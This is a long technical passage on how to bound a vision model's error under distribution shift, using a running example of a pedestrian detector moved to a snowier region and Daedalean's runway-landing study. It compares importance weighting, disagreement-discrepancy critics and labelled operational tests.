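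Statisticians often summarise this loss of precision as an effective sample size, n / E_S[w²], which here is 10,000 / 5.15, or about 1,940. This is roughly the number of unweighted images that would give the same precision if the detector's errors were unrelated to the weights. But the detector does worst in snow, where the weights are largest, so 1,940 is an overestimate. About 880 labelled images from the north would measure the error as precisely as the 10,000 from home, and the estimate would not depend on covariate shift, overlap or a forecast of the northern weather.

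If the company can't get northern labels, it can still change the mix of images in its own test set. Suppose it replaces 900 clear-day images with snow images from the next winter at home, so that snow makes up 10% of the set. The weight for snow falls from 20 to 2, the largest weight is now the 2.5 for night, and the effective sample size rises to about 6,400. With the same number of images, Hoeffding's ceiling falls from 35% to 8.7%, and the 9.4% ceiling, which needs no knowledge of the miss rates, falls to 6.1%. The theory's most useful practical result is this estimate of how much each batch of images would help. The divergence bounds also favor collecting snow first, but they don't give such a figure.

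### Weights with no maximum

The weights always have a maximum when there are four weather conditions, but often don't when the measurements are continuous. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same width and means only 0.05 standard deviations apart. The curves look the same on a graph, but the ratio between them grows without limit in the tail, so a bound that depends on the largest weight is infinite.

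The enormous weights occur only where both curves are almost zero, and the second moment is 1.0025, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 9,975. Cortes and colleagues prove that a finite second moment is enough for a guarantee, even when the weights have no maximum. However, the margin in this guarantee shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of four times. The constants are also large. With a second moment of 5.15, 10,000 images and one of the simplest possible model classes, the margin is 49 percentage points, partly because the theorem covers every model in the class at once. The theorem is more useful as evidence that weighting eventually works than as a source of figures for an assurance case.

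The second moment can be infinite. For two bell curves, this happens when the source's standard deviation is less than about 71% of the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers on a two-dimensional task by minimising the weighted error. When the source's standard deviation was 75% of the target's, the classifiers learned quickly. When it was 30%, their error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples, no better than guessing, because a few extreme examples had nearly all the weight.

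The size of the weights therefore depends on the direction of the shift. They are small for a company that tests in a region with every kind of weather and then sells in a mild one, and larger for the company in the example, which does the reverse.

### Making the weights smaller

Practitioners often cap large weights at an arbitrary value. If the company capped its weights at 10, the estimate would fall to 3.7%, and the smaller variance would make this wrong answer look more precise. To restore a valid upper bound, the company would have to add the largest amount that capping could have removed from the estimate. Snow makes up 1% of the source images and each snow image loses 10 units of weight, so the company would have to add 10 percentage points, which is more than capping takes off the bound. Capping did not help in the training experiments of Cortes and colleagues either. It made no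 difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then the classifiers got worse.

A gentler method raises every weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear regression at each of several powers and average the results, using a formula to set how much each one counts. They prove that as the samples grow, the average's excess error on the target domain approaches that of the best possible average of the same regressions. The proof covers the case where no linear model fits exactly. It requires the true weights to be bounded and the estimated weights to become accurate fast enough.

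They tested the method on simulated data and on American birth records, predicting birth weights in 2024 with regressions fitted to between 50 and 200 records from 2016. At every sample size, their average did best and full weighting did worse than no weighting. The second result suggests that the variance added by full weighting outweighed the benefit of the correction.

That warning is useful for training, but partial weighting is unsafe for measuring error. If the company took the square root of its weights, its estimate would be 2.6%, about half the true error. A model trained with biased weights may still be good, and a separate test can show whether it is, but there is no such second check on a biased test.

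### Estimating the weights

So far the company has known its weights exactly. For images described by thousands of pixels, it would have to estimate them from unlabelled examples of both domains. Each weight is a ratio of two densities. Researchers estimate this ratio directly because density estimation is so hard that estimating each density and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly, according to Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2008) in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

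One way is to train the domain classifier from the previous section, again on equal numbers of home and northern images, to output q(x), the probability that image x came from the north. The weight is then

w(x) = q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

Reweighting requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, whereas the divergence estimate needed only its predicted label, home or north. Small errors in the probability matter most where the weights are large. The correct probability for a snow image is 20/21, or 95.2%. If the classifier outputs 97%, the weight is 32 and the estimated northern error is 6.4%, and if it outputs 93%, the weight is 13 and the estimate is 4.1%.

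Kernel mean matching finds weights that make the home images resemble the northern ones on average, without using probabilities. For example, if 20% of the northern images show snow, snow images should make up 20% of the total weight at home. The method matches a very large set of such averages at once. The kernel, a formula for how similar two images are, determines which averages are matched. Other methods fit the ratio as a function by minimising its squared error or a similar measure of mismatch.

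Whichever method the company uses, errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. If it uses estimated weights ŵ in place of the true weights w, the expected result can differ from the target error by as much as E_S|ŵ(x) − w(x)|, the average error in the weights. For example, if it sets the weight for snow at 15 instead of 20, the average error is 0.05, so a valid ceiling must be five percentage points higher. The estimate is only 0.6 points too low, but the company can't tell without knowing the miss rate in snow.

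A worse problem is that nobody can compute the allowance for error in the weights without knowing the true weights. More labelled home images shrink the Hoeffding and Bernstein margins but do not reduce this error. The 99% confidence then applies to an imaginary region whose mix of images matches the estimated weights.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, address the hardest case, where the weights are unknown and have no maximum. They first estimate the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of both domains. With an equal mixture, this ratio can never exceed 2, and the company's weights, which run from 0.43 to 20, become ratios between 0.6 and 1.9. The researchers then cap the estimates just below 2 and convert them back into ordinary weights. This conversion magnifies errors, so an error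 of 0.01 in the ratio for snow would change its weight from 20 to about 18 or 22.5.

Liu and colleagues prove rates at which the estimated weights approach the true ones and a regression trained with them learns, provided that the mixture ratio is smooth and very large weights are rare enough. If unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones, their regression learns almost as fast as any method could. In the least smooth case they cover, the number of unlabelled examples has to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. Ignoring constants, that suggests about 100 million unlabelled examples for 10,000 labelled ones.

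The paper is purely theoretical and concerns regression with squared error. The constants in its theorems depend on properties of the two domains that a developer would not know. So the theorems give good reason to believe that developers can learn weights from enough data, but a developer cannot use them to work out how wrong a particular set of weights is.

### Pixels, learned features or weather

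The company in the example weights images by weather rather than by pixels. More generally, it can weight images by any summary z, using the ratio p_T(z) / p_S(z). The densities cancel as before, as long as the detector's error rate for each value of z is the same in both domains.

A more detailed summary makes this condition more plausible but makes overlap harder to achieve. It also makes the weights more variable, because the weight of a broad category is the average of the weights of the narrower categories within it. Adding detail therefore reduces the risk that the assumption is false but increases the risk that the margin is too large.

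If the summary is the full set of pixels, the condition follows from covariate shift alone, but overlap can easily fail. With the new camera from the previous section, which has a faint noise pattern, a good enough domain classifier recognises every home image as a home image, so every weight is zero and the weighted error is 0%. The divergence bound for this camera was 102%, which is true but useless. Pixel weighting instead gives a precise figure that is false, and if the company has normalised its weights, it can't use their average to catch the mistake.

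A network might learn features that leave out the noise pattern. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that learns a small set of features from labelled source data, estimates the weights on those features, and then trains a classifier with those weights. The main results assume that the features keep everything in the input that bears on the label, in which case the probability of each label given the features is the same in both domains.

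Weighting on only the relevant inputs can greatly reduce the amount of labelled data needed. In one of their models, a single input determines the label probabilities, and the distributions of the other, irrelevant inputs may also shift. If the developer weights on all the inputs, each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the leading term of the excess loss by up to 4/3. Weighting on the relevant input alone avoids this increase. With ten irrelevant inputs and a factor of 1.27 for each, weighting on all the inputs takes about eleven times as much labelled data to reach the same excess loss.

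Jiao and colleagues also prove that the rate of learning depends on the number of features, not the number of raw inputs. This is an improvement, but the rate is still slow. With ten features and a moderately smooth problem, halving their upper limit on the excess loss takes about 4,000 times as much data. If the rate depended on the raw inputs and there were a thousand of them, it would take 2^1002 times as much.

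Their experiments used two synthetic datasets, three small tables of medical data, and Office-Caltech, a collection of 2,533 photographs of objects from four sources. On all six datasets, weighting on features was the most accurate of the four variants compared. On Office-Caltech it scored 68.9%, against 67.2% with weights estimated from the raw images and 66.7% with no weights. But when all methods started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, unweighted training did better in three of the four tests that each held out one source of photographs as the target. In one of these three, it scored 95.8%, against 85.9% for weighting on features. The experiments also used partial weights, although the theorems concern full weights.

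For an assurance case, the weak point is the assumption about the features. If the network discards information that matters, the same features can go with different labels in the two domains. For example, if only 1% of the training images show snow, the network may well discard details that matter in snow. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this mismatch in labels in their general bound, but measuring it requires labels from the target domain, as measuring λ did.

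Weather categories require no learned features or domain classifier. The company can take the northern shares from weather records and traffic counts, but it has to assume that the detector's miss rate in snow is the same in both regions. If that rate is 25% in the north instead of 12%, the target error is 7.5%, just above the 7.4% ceiling. The shares can also be wrong. In a winter when snow makes up 30% of the northern images and clear days only 20%, the error is 6.0% even if every miss rate is right.

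Finer categories make the assumption more plausible, but they soon leave the company with too few images in some categories. Suppose it divides snow into day and night, and only 10 of its 100 snow images were taken at night, compared with half of the northern ones. The weight for snow at night is then 100, and the effective sample size falls from 1,940 to about 820. Most of the estimate's precision would depend on those ten images.

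Even so, weather categories are the easiest of the three to defend in an assurance case, because a reviewer can understand and challenge each assumption, which isn't practical with thousands of weights computed from pixels. For example, a reviewer can ask whether snow in the north looks like snow at home, and the company could check by labelling a hundred northern snow images and comparing the miss rate with the one for snow at home.

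## The view that unlabelled data from the operating domain can bound the error

Unlabelled northern images are easy to collect, because a test car can record thousands in a day and nobody has to mark the pedestrians. Reweighting uses them only to estimate how common each kind of scene is in the north. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also run the model on them, and train a second model to disagree with the first on these target images while agreeing with it on source images. They argue that if even this second model can't disagree with the first often, the first model's predictions probably don't often differ from the true labels either.

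### From an identity to a bound

The disagreement discrepancy of two models is how much more often they disagree on the target domain than on the source domain:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

Let y* be the true labelling rule, which Rosenfeld and Garg take to be the same in both domains. A model's disagreement with y* is simply its error, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*).

For the company's detector this reads 4.90% = 1.97% + 2.93 points. The company can't compute the 2.93 without northern labels, so it puts a second model h′, called the critic, in the place of y*. The bound then rests on one assumption, that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels:

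Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

The critic doesn't have to classify any image correctly. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by pointing out that developers train the critic to choose labels that make a particular model fail, whereas nobody chooses the true labels for that purpose.

To build a critic, the company freezes its trained network and adds one new linear layer, which reads either the network's internal features or only its final output scores. It trains this layer to reproduce the detector's answers on home images and to give different answers on northern ones. It repeats the training from several starting points and keeps the critic with the largest discrepancy, which errs on the side of caution. Then it measures the source error and the discrepancy on n_S labelled source images and n_T unlabelled target images that it kept out of training. If the assumption holds, then with probability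 at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

The last term is Hoeffding's margin for the whole sum. A target image adds 0 or 1 to the count of disagreements. A source image counts towards both the error and the discrepancy, so its net contribution runs from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide. Hoeffding's inequality squares the ranges, which gives the 4. With 10,000 images from each region and δ = 0.01, the margin is 3.4 points. A million northern images would reduce it only to 3.0, because almost all of the margin then comes from the labelled home images.

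### Why the critic can beat the divergence

The HΔH-divergence is based on the worst pair of models in a class, but the company cares about only one model. If the detector and the critic both belong to H, their discrepancy is at most half the divergence and may be much smaller.

Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with squares and circles on a plane, which a model has to separate with a straight line. The source and target shapes lie in different parts of the plane, so a line can separate the two domains perfectly and the divergence is at its maximum. But if the critic must also be a straight line and agree with the model on the source shapes, it can disagree on only about half of the target shapes. This limits the error to about 50% instead of 100%. A more complicated boundary could reverse every target label, but they consider such a boundary implausible. They note that if the true labels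 were ever the worst possible ones, someone would have seen a model with exactly 0% accuracy.

How much the company gains depends on how much freedom it gives the critic. So far every image in the example has contained a pedestrian, so the company could find the misses without labels by looking for images in which the detector reports no pedestrian. Suppose instead that some images contain no pedestrian, that nobody has labelled which ones, and that the error rates in the table include false alarms.

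A critic that can recognise all four weather conditions does best by disagreeing with the detector on every night image and every snow image, and agreeing with it on the rest. This gives the same 42% as the divergence bound, before the margin is added and without the λ term.

Now suppose the critic receives only the detector's confidence score and can change only the threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian. Its output then differs from the detector's on images whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. Say these are 2% of clear-day images, 5% of rain images, 15% of night images and 40% of snow images. They then make up 4.7% of home images and 14.6% of northern ones, so the discrepancy is about 10 points and the ceiling, including the margin, is about 15%.

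The improvement from 42% comes entirely from restricting the critic, but that restriction can also make the bound false. Suppose the detector gets 70% of northern snow images wrong, because the snow there is unlike any in its training data, but its scores are distributed as before. The target error is now 16.5%, while the bound is still 15% because it depends on the detector's outputs and not on whether they are right.

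### Eleven datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The shifts included satellite images from later years, tissue slides from other hospitals, photographs degraded by frost or blur, and drawings of objects the model had seen only in photographs. They trained networks in the ordinary way and with four methods, two of them domain-adversarial, that also use unlabelled target images. They set δ to 0.01.

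They compared their bound with four methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. All four use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label:

- Average confidence takes the mean confidence on target images as the accuracy.
- Difference of confidences adds the fall in mean confidence between the two domains to the source error.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the threshold below which the share of source images equals the source error, and then counts the target images below it.
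- Confidence optimal transport measures how far the predicted probabilities on target images lie from the labels in the source data.

The table leaves out the domain-adversarial networks. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Coverage | Mean gap from true error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on full features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic on output scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
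| Critic on output scores, no sampling margin | 75.6% | 8.3 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 points |
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points |

An unbiased estimator should underestimate the error about half the time, so its coverage should be near 50%, not 99%. But coverage of 12% to 30% means that the four estimators usually underestimate the error, and the underestimation grew as the true error rose. A developer relying on them would get the most misleading figures for the most dangerous shifts. In the published version of the paper, Rosenfeld and Garg concede that their method predicts the error no better than the best estimators do. Its advantage is that it rarely underestimates the error.

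Adding a safety margin to an estimator might give the same advantage. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, setting the margin on all but one of the datasets and testing it on the one left out. With a target of 95% coverage, average thresholded confidence reached 94.4%, and its mean gap was 15 points, the same as the critic's. This is close to the critic's performance, even though no theorem supports the method. But when the padded estimator was too optimistic, it was off by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic.

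The 98.9% coverage is also partly due to the sampling margin. Without it, coverage falls to 75.6%. Some of the target sets had as few as 68 images, for which the margin alone is at least 18 points. Larger samples would shrink the margin and make the bound more useful, but they would also expose any case in which the critic's discrepancy was too small. The published averages don't show how many such cases there were.

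### Networks trained to hide the shift

After domain-adversarial training, the coverage of the output-score version fell to 75%. When it failed, it understated the error by 5.3 points on average. Rosenfeld and Garg could predict that the bound would be less reliable here, because any good critic doubles as a domain classifier. Guess "target" whenever the critic and the model disagree, and "source" whenever they agree. With equal numbers of images from each domain, this guess is right with probability

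(1 + Δ(h, h′)) / 2.

Domain-adversarial training makes it harder for any such classifier to tell the domains apart. If the best one reaches only 55% accuracy, no critic of that kind can have a discrepancy above 10 points, whatever the model's real error. The training therefore lowers the maximum possible discrepancy without necessarily lowering the error. The full-feature version of the bound still held in every case, although its mean gap was 19 points.

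This failure is predictable, so a developer can avoid it by not applying the bound to such networks. That is an advantage over the four estimators, whose failures cannot be predicted in this way. Their coverage on the same networks was between 2% and 18%.

### A critic with conflicting instructions

Another problem arises when the same kind of image occurs in both domains. The company trains its critic to agree with the detector on snow images from home and disagree with it on snow images from the north, even if the two look identical. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree with the model more than necessary. They train a domain classifier and use it to give less weight to disagreement on target images that could have come from the source.

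When Mishra and Liu reran the experiment, they again found coverage of 98.9% for the original method on ordinary networks. Their own version cut the mean gap from 15 to 12 points, but its coverage fell to 93.4%. It therefore failed in almost 7% of cases, whereas a valid bound with δ = 0.01 should fail in about 1%. They suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

Their theory also assumes that, where the domains overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to the target error than to the source error. The company's detector violates this assumption, because its error rises when the mix of shared weather conditions changes. All four conditions occur in both regions, so if the overlap includes them all, the assumption implies that the northern error is at most 1.97%. In practice the weighting reduces the problem, because a good domain classifier would give a snow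 image a 95% chance of being northern and leave its weight almost unchanged.

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues found a fault that works in the opposite direction and makes critics too weak. Training can't directly maximise the number of disagreements, because that number jumps as the critic changes and gives no useful gradient. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, also achieves the original aim. Marchant and colleagues proved that the usual surrogates for the discrepancy are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two labels.

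The best critic contradicts the model on every input that is more common in the target domain than in the source. For the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg used, with K labels, a perfectly trained critic does so only if the source density divided by the target density is below

K / (2K − 2).

With two labels this is 1, the correct value, so a detector that only answers yes or no is unaffected. With ten labels it is 0.56. Suppose a system that sorts road users into ten types sees night scenes in 25% of its home images and 35% of its northern ones, a ratio of 0.71. The best critic would contradict the system on every night scene and gain 10 points of discrepancy. Because 0.71 is above 0.56, the trained critic agrees with the system on those scenes, and the ceiling comes out 10 points lower. To the developer this looks like a tighter bound, but the true error may exceed it.

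The flawed loss compares the critic's score for the model's label with the average of its scores for all the others, although a single higher score is enough to disagree. Marchant and colleagues replace it with

−ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's label. This mirrors the standard loss for agreement, −ln p. They repeated the original experiments with both losses, and theirs found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. After domain-adversarial training, the number of broken bounds fell from 13 to 6. But for small values of δ, both losses still broke the bound more often than δ allows.

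They also state that the new loss is consistent for any number of labels, but their proof has a gap. For an image that is 1.5 times as common in the target domain as in the source, the new loss is smallest when p is 40%, however the critic divides the other 60%. If the critic gives 30% to each of two other labels, the model's label still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees when it should disagree. The proof fails in this case because it assumes that the top label always has more than half of the probability. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half would close the gap. The gap does not affect the better experimental results.

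A stronger critic also raises the ceiling. These are some of the figures that Marchant and colleagues report for networks trained in the ordinary way:

| Shift | True error | Ceiling, original loss | Ceiling, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with added frost, 10 labels | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| Small photographs with motion blur, 100 labels | 35.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Satellite images from later years | 41.5% | 71.2% | 88.3% |
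| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 26.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar categories, unfamiliar subtypes, 13 labels | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |

They computed each bound once and warn against comparing single pairs, so the last row doesn't prove that the new loss is worse there, but a bound in that row is below the true error. The other rows suggest that the original method's bounds were tight partly because it failed to find the strongest critic. Of these datasets, the wildlife cameras are the closest to a change of site or sensor, and both bounds for them are vacuous.

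Marchant and colleagues also altered target images slightly to increase the model's error without a matching increase in the bound. With half of the images altered in the 13-label task, the true error was 69.7%, while the two bounds were 45% and 47%. Changes caused by ordinary weather aren't chosen to exploit a detector's weaknesses, but the test shows that a better loss can't make the bound valid when the assumption fails.

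### Is the assumption reasonable?

No method can bound the error under shift without an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that trusting an accuracy estimator also requires one, but that it is left unstated. Their own assumption is explicit and simple enough to debate, and it correctly predicted the trouble with domain-adversarial training.

They can also test the assumption afterwards, using target labels. If the ceiling exceeds the measured target error by a large enough margin, the assumption almost certainly held. Among ordinary networks and shifts with at least 500 target images, they could confirm it in 55.7% of cases for critics on full features and 25.7% for critics on output scores. The remaining cases are undecided, and they found no sign of a failure rate above δ. The evidence is therefore stronger for critics on full features, which have a mean gap of 28 points, than for critics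 on output scores, which a developer would prefer to use.

Success on benchmarks is weak evidence that the bound will hold in the next domain. The coverage figures are consistent with one failure in 90 cases. Even if these cases had been independent random draws from all the shifts companies will ever face, they would show with 99% confidence only that the bound fails for at most about 7% of shifts. But they came from 11 datasets that researchers had chosen, with several networks tested on each shift. Rosenfeld and Garg write that whether to trust a black box with a perfect record is "a centuries-old philosophical problem", and cite David Hume. They are referring to the estimators, but the same problem applies to their own assumption. They accept that good coverage doesn't prove the assumption, and rely on its simplicity to make it credible elsewhere. Marchant and colleagues conclude from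 their experiments that the assumption does not always hold in practice.

Simplicity helps only if the company can say why the assumption should hold in the north. It could argue that the network's features already separate pedestrians from background in any weather, so a simple rule on those features would label northern images correctly. If the critic's class contains such a rule, the best critic's discrepancy is at least that of the true labels. But this argument assumes that the features work in northern snow, which is what is in doubt. A change in the correct labels, as with the oncoming car in Britain, is a separate problem, and Mishra and Liu show that the bound then does need λ.

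Rosenfeld and Garg noticed that when they restricted the critic too much, it learned slowly and unevenly to agree with the model on source images. They turned this into a score that needs no target labels and roughly tracks how far the bound lies above or below the true error. A poor score is a good reason to distrust the bound, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold even when the score is good.

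A high ceiling is more useful to the company than a low one. If the ceiling rises sharply when new northern images arrive, the company has a reason to label some of them before it sells more cars. A low ceiling supports a safety claim only if the assumption holds, and the company needs labels to confirm that. With 10,000 labelled images from each region and δ = 0.01, the ceiling, before its own margin is added, would have to exceed the measured northern error by 4.3 points to confirm the assumption. With those labels, the company could bound the error directly and would not need a critic.

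## The view that the number must come from labelled tests in the operating domain

The true error in the north is 4.9%, so if the company labelled 10,000 independent images from there, it would find about 490 errors. Hoeffding's margin would then put the ceiling at 6.4%. Using the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of errors in n independent trials, would lower the ceiling to 5.4%. This is closer to the true error than any earlier ceiling, and it requires no assumption about how the north differs from home.

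It assumes that the images are independent and represent the conditions the detector will meet, and both assumptions are harder to satisfy than they sound.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

In aviation, the main advocates of this view are EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. EASA published their first joint report in 2020. Daedalean then applied the report's methods in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*.

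Proponents of this view divide generalization bounds into two types. The first type uses the complexity of the model or the way it was trained, and usually needs no data beyond the training set. For large networks these bounds are often vacuous, and even the better ones are far above the error rates measured in tests (a later section gives the values). The second type uses only the results of tests on fresh data. Once the developers have fixed the model, each new image is a trial that the model passes or fails, and the same statistics apply whether the model has a thousand weights or a billion. These bounds need a lot of labelled data, however, and don't explain why the model works.

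Balduzzi and colleagues would take the performance figure from evaluation and use complexity to check for overfitting. They compare this to ordinary software assurance, in which engineers both run a program and examine its code.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the test data away from the developers. Daedalean sets aside some recordings as test data right after the flights and leaves them unlabelled until the final check, so nobody can tune a model to their labels. The second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), allows developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control. It also calls it "an essential prerequisite" that the inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development. An evaluation bound therefore still depends on this assumption about the domain,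 even though it needs none about the model.

### A landing system for small aircraft

Daedalean's system guides a small aircraft towards a runway in daylight, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles away. A camera takes six images per second. One neural network finds the runway, and a second works out its geometry from a 128 × 128 pixel crop. Ordinary software uses this geometry and the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result over time.

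The second network has six outputs. Two are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the vanishing point, where the edges of the runway would meet if extended. Three are angles, called inclination, left-right and bisector, and the sixth is the distance in pixels to the threshold, the near end of the runway. The network is an ensemble of four networks and also estimates how uncertain each output is.

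These outputs are measurements, so an error is a matter of degree and has no obvious maximum, which rules out Hoeffding's inequality. Balduzzi and colleagues instead divide each error by the standard deviation that the ensemble predicted for it, and assume that the results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. On n independent test images, the measured mean then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

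|μ − measured mean| ≤ √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n.

The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, comes from the normal distribution and grows very slowly as δ shrinks, reaching only about 4.05 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The formula still contains the unknown σ. They assume σ is below 5, which they consider conservative, and then use the same data to narrow it down.

They set δ to 10⁻⁷/12, so that the intervals for all six outputs hold together with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁷. For a million test images, the results are as follows, in units of the predicted standard deviation:

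| Output | Measured mean | Interval for μ | Measured standard deviation | Interval for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
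| Bisector | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Threshold distance | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

All the standard deviations are below 1, so the errors vary less than the ensemble predicted. If the normal distribution is right, even the least favourable values for the threshold distance imply that the error exceeds three predicted standard deviations on only about 0.06% of images. But the paper's plots depart from the normal distribution mainly at the extremes, and the 0.06% figure is calculated from those extremes.

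The million test images did not exist, because the system was still in its design phase and Daedalean did not collect a test set for the project. The measured values come from six validation sets of about 2,000 images each. Developers use validation images to choose between models, and Balduzzi and colleagues assumed "optimistically" that a million test images would give the same values. With 12,000 images instead of a million, the margin on each mean would be 0.26 rather than 0.029.

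They estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames per second, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. The 46 hours include only the time with a runway in view. Three two-hour flights in Florida produced about 20,000 usable images, and at that rate a million would take about 300 hours. This would be expensive, but an aircraft manufacturer could afford it.

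The 10⁻⁷ covers only the chance of drawing an unlucky test set. The chance that the errors are not normally distributed, or that the test flights do not represent later ones, is surely much greater than one in ten million, and more images from the same flights would not reduce it.

### How shift gets back in

Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the table because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the predicted glide slope (the aircraft's path of descent) vertically and skewed their later analysis of the whole system.

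That analysis simulates landings by drawing a fresh error for each frame from the distributions in the table. The filter smooths these errors very well because independent errors in successive frames tend to cancel, but it can't remove a constant bias. The omitted runway had that kind of error, and it is also the clearest case of shift in the study. Leaving it out is defensible in a demonstration of the method, but in an assurance case the bound would then apply only to a set of runways from which someone had removed a known failure.

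Partway through training, the model's median error in the vertical position of the vanishing point was 1.6 pixels on held-out images of familiar runways and 16.8 pixels on runways excluded from training. Its predicted uncertainty was also too low on the excluded runways. If the errors were normally distributed and the predicted uncertainty were correct, 68% of errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation. For this output, 73% did on the familiar runways and only 23% on the excluded ones. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on.

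The errors were also correlated over time. On approaches in the training set, the correlation time was about three seconds, or 18 frames, so a million frames carry roughly as much information as 55,000 independent ones. That widens the margin on the means from 0.029 to 0.12. At 30 frames per second, the million images would take nine hours to collect but would carry even less information.

Even this correction is too small, because the calculation subtracts the average error of each approach before measuring the correlation, which removes any bias that lasts for the whole approach. If errors depend on the runway, the number of runways matters more than the number of frames. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) splits another set of landing images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, because a random split would put near-copies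 of the training images into the validation set.

Daedalean's data came from 14 airports. If these had been a random sample and none had a biased runway, the zero-failure rule would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 28% of airports have one. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 460 airports, however many images the company took at each.

Balduzzi and colleagues' data lacked some conditions entirely. They divided the permitted range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found training or validation images in about 70% of them. The empty cells correspond to approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent well to one side of the runway. The data also had no desert surroundings, no runways wider than 50 metres, and too little bad weather. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the data are not complete enough. They did not estimate the operating distribution,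 and they note that matching it is a stricter requirement than coverage, which needs only one image per cell.

The company in the north could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose its test drivers stay at home in the worst weather, so that snow makes up 10% of the test images instead of 20%. The measured error is then about 4.0%, and the binomial upper bound for 10,000 images is 4.5%, below the true error of 4.9%. Every image is northern and correctly labelled, but the test measures error on a domain with less snow than the operating domain.

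*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) raises the more general objection that test data alone cannot readily distinguish a model that has learned something general from one that relies on a coincidence in the data. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of performance on inputs that the test set does not cover. This matters for an evaluation bound only if the operational images come from a different distribution than the test images, because a coincidence that holds throughout a shared distribution is harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues checked for such coincidences by blurring either the runway or its surroundings. Blurring the runway usually increased the errors much more, which suggests that the network relied mostly on the runway.

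### A guard for the assumption

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test set, so Daedalean added a component to reject unfamiliar inputs during flight. It computes a score from the ensemble's predicted uncertainty, part of which comes from disagreement among the ensemble's four members, and rejects any image whose score is above a threshold.

At the chosen threshold, the guard accepted 96.4% of valid runway images (recall), and 98.6% of the images it accepted were valid (precision). Both figures refer to valid images, since recall rises in the study as the threshold becomes more lenient. The precision depends on how many invalid images the evaluation included, and would be lower in a flight with more of them.

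The invalid images were mainly crops in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway. Recognising these is useful, since the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges during one test flight. But the bias came from real runways with unfamiliar features. The guard relies on predicted uncertainty, which was far too low on the excluded runways in metrics taken partway through training. High precision and recall on false runways are therefore weak evidence that the guard would detect a shift to new runways.

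The valid images that the guard rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. If the system gives no guidance for such images, the error bound covers only the remaining images, and the assurance case needs a second figure for how often guidance is missing. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) extends this idea with a network that predicts uncertainties for points on the runway and a new method for detecting outliers.

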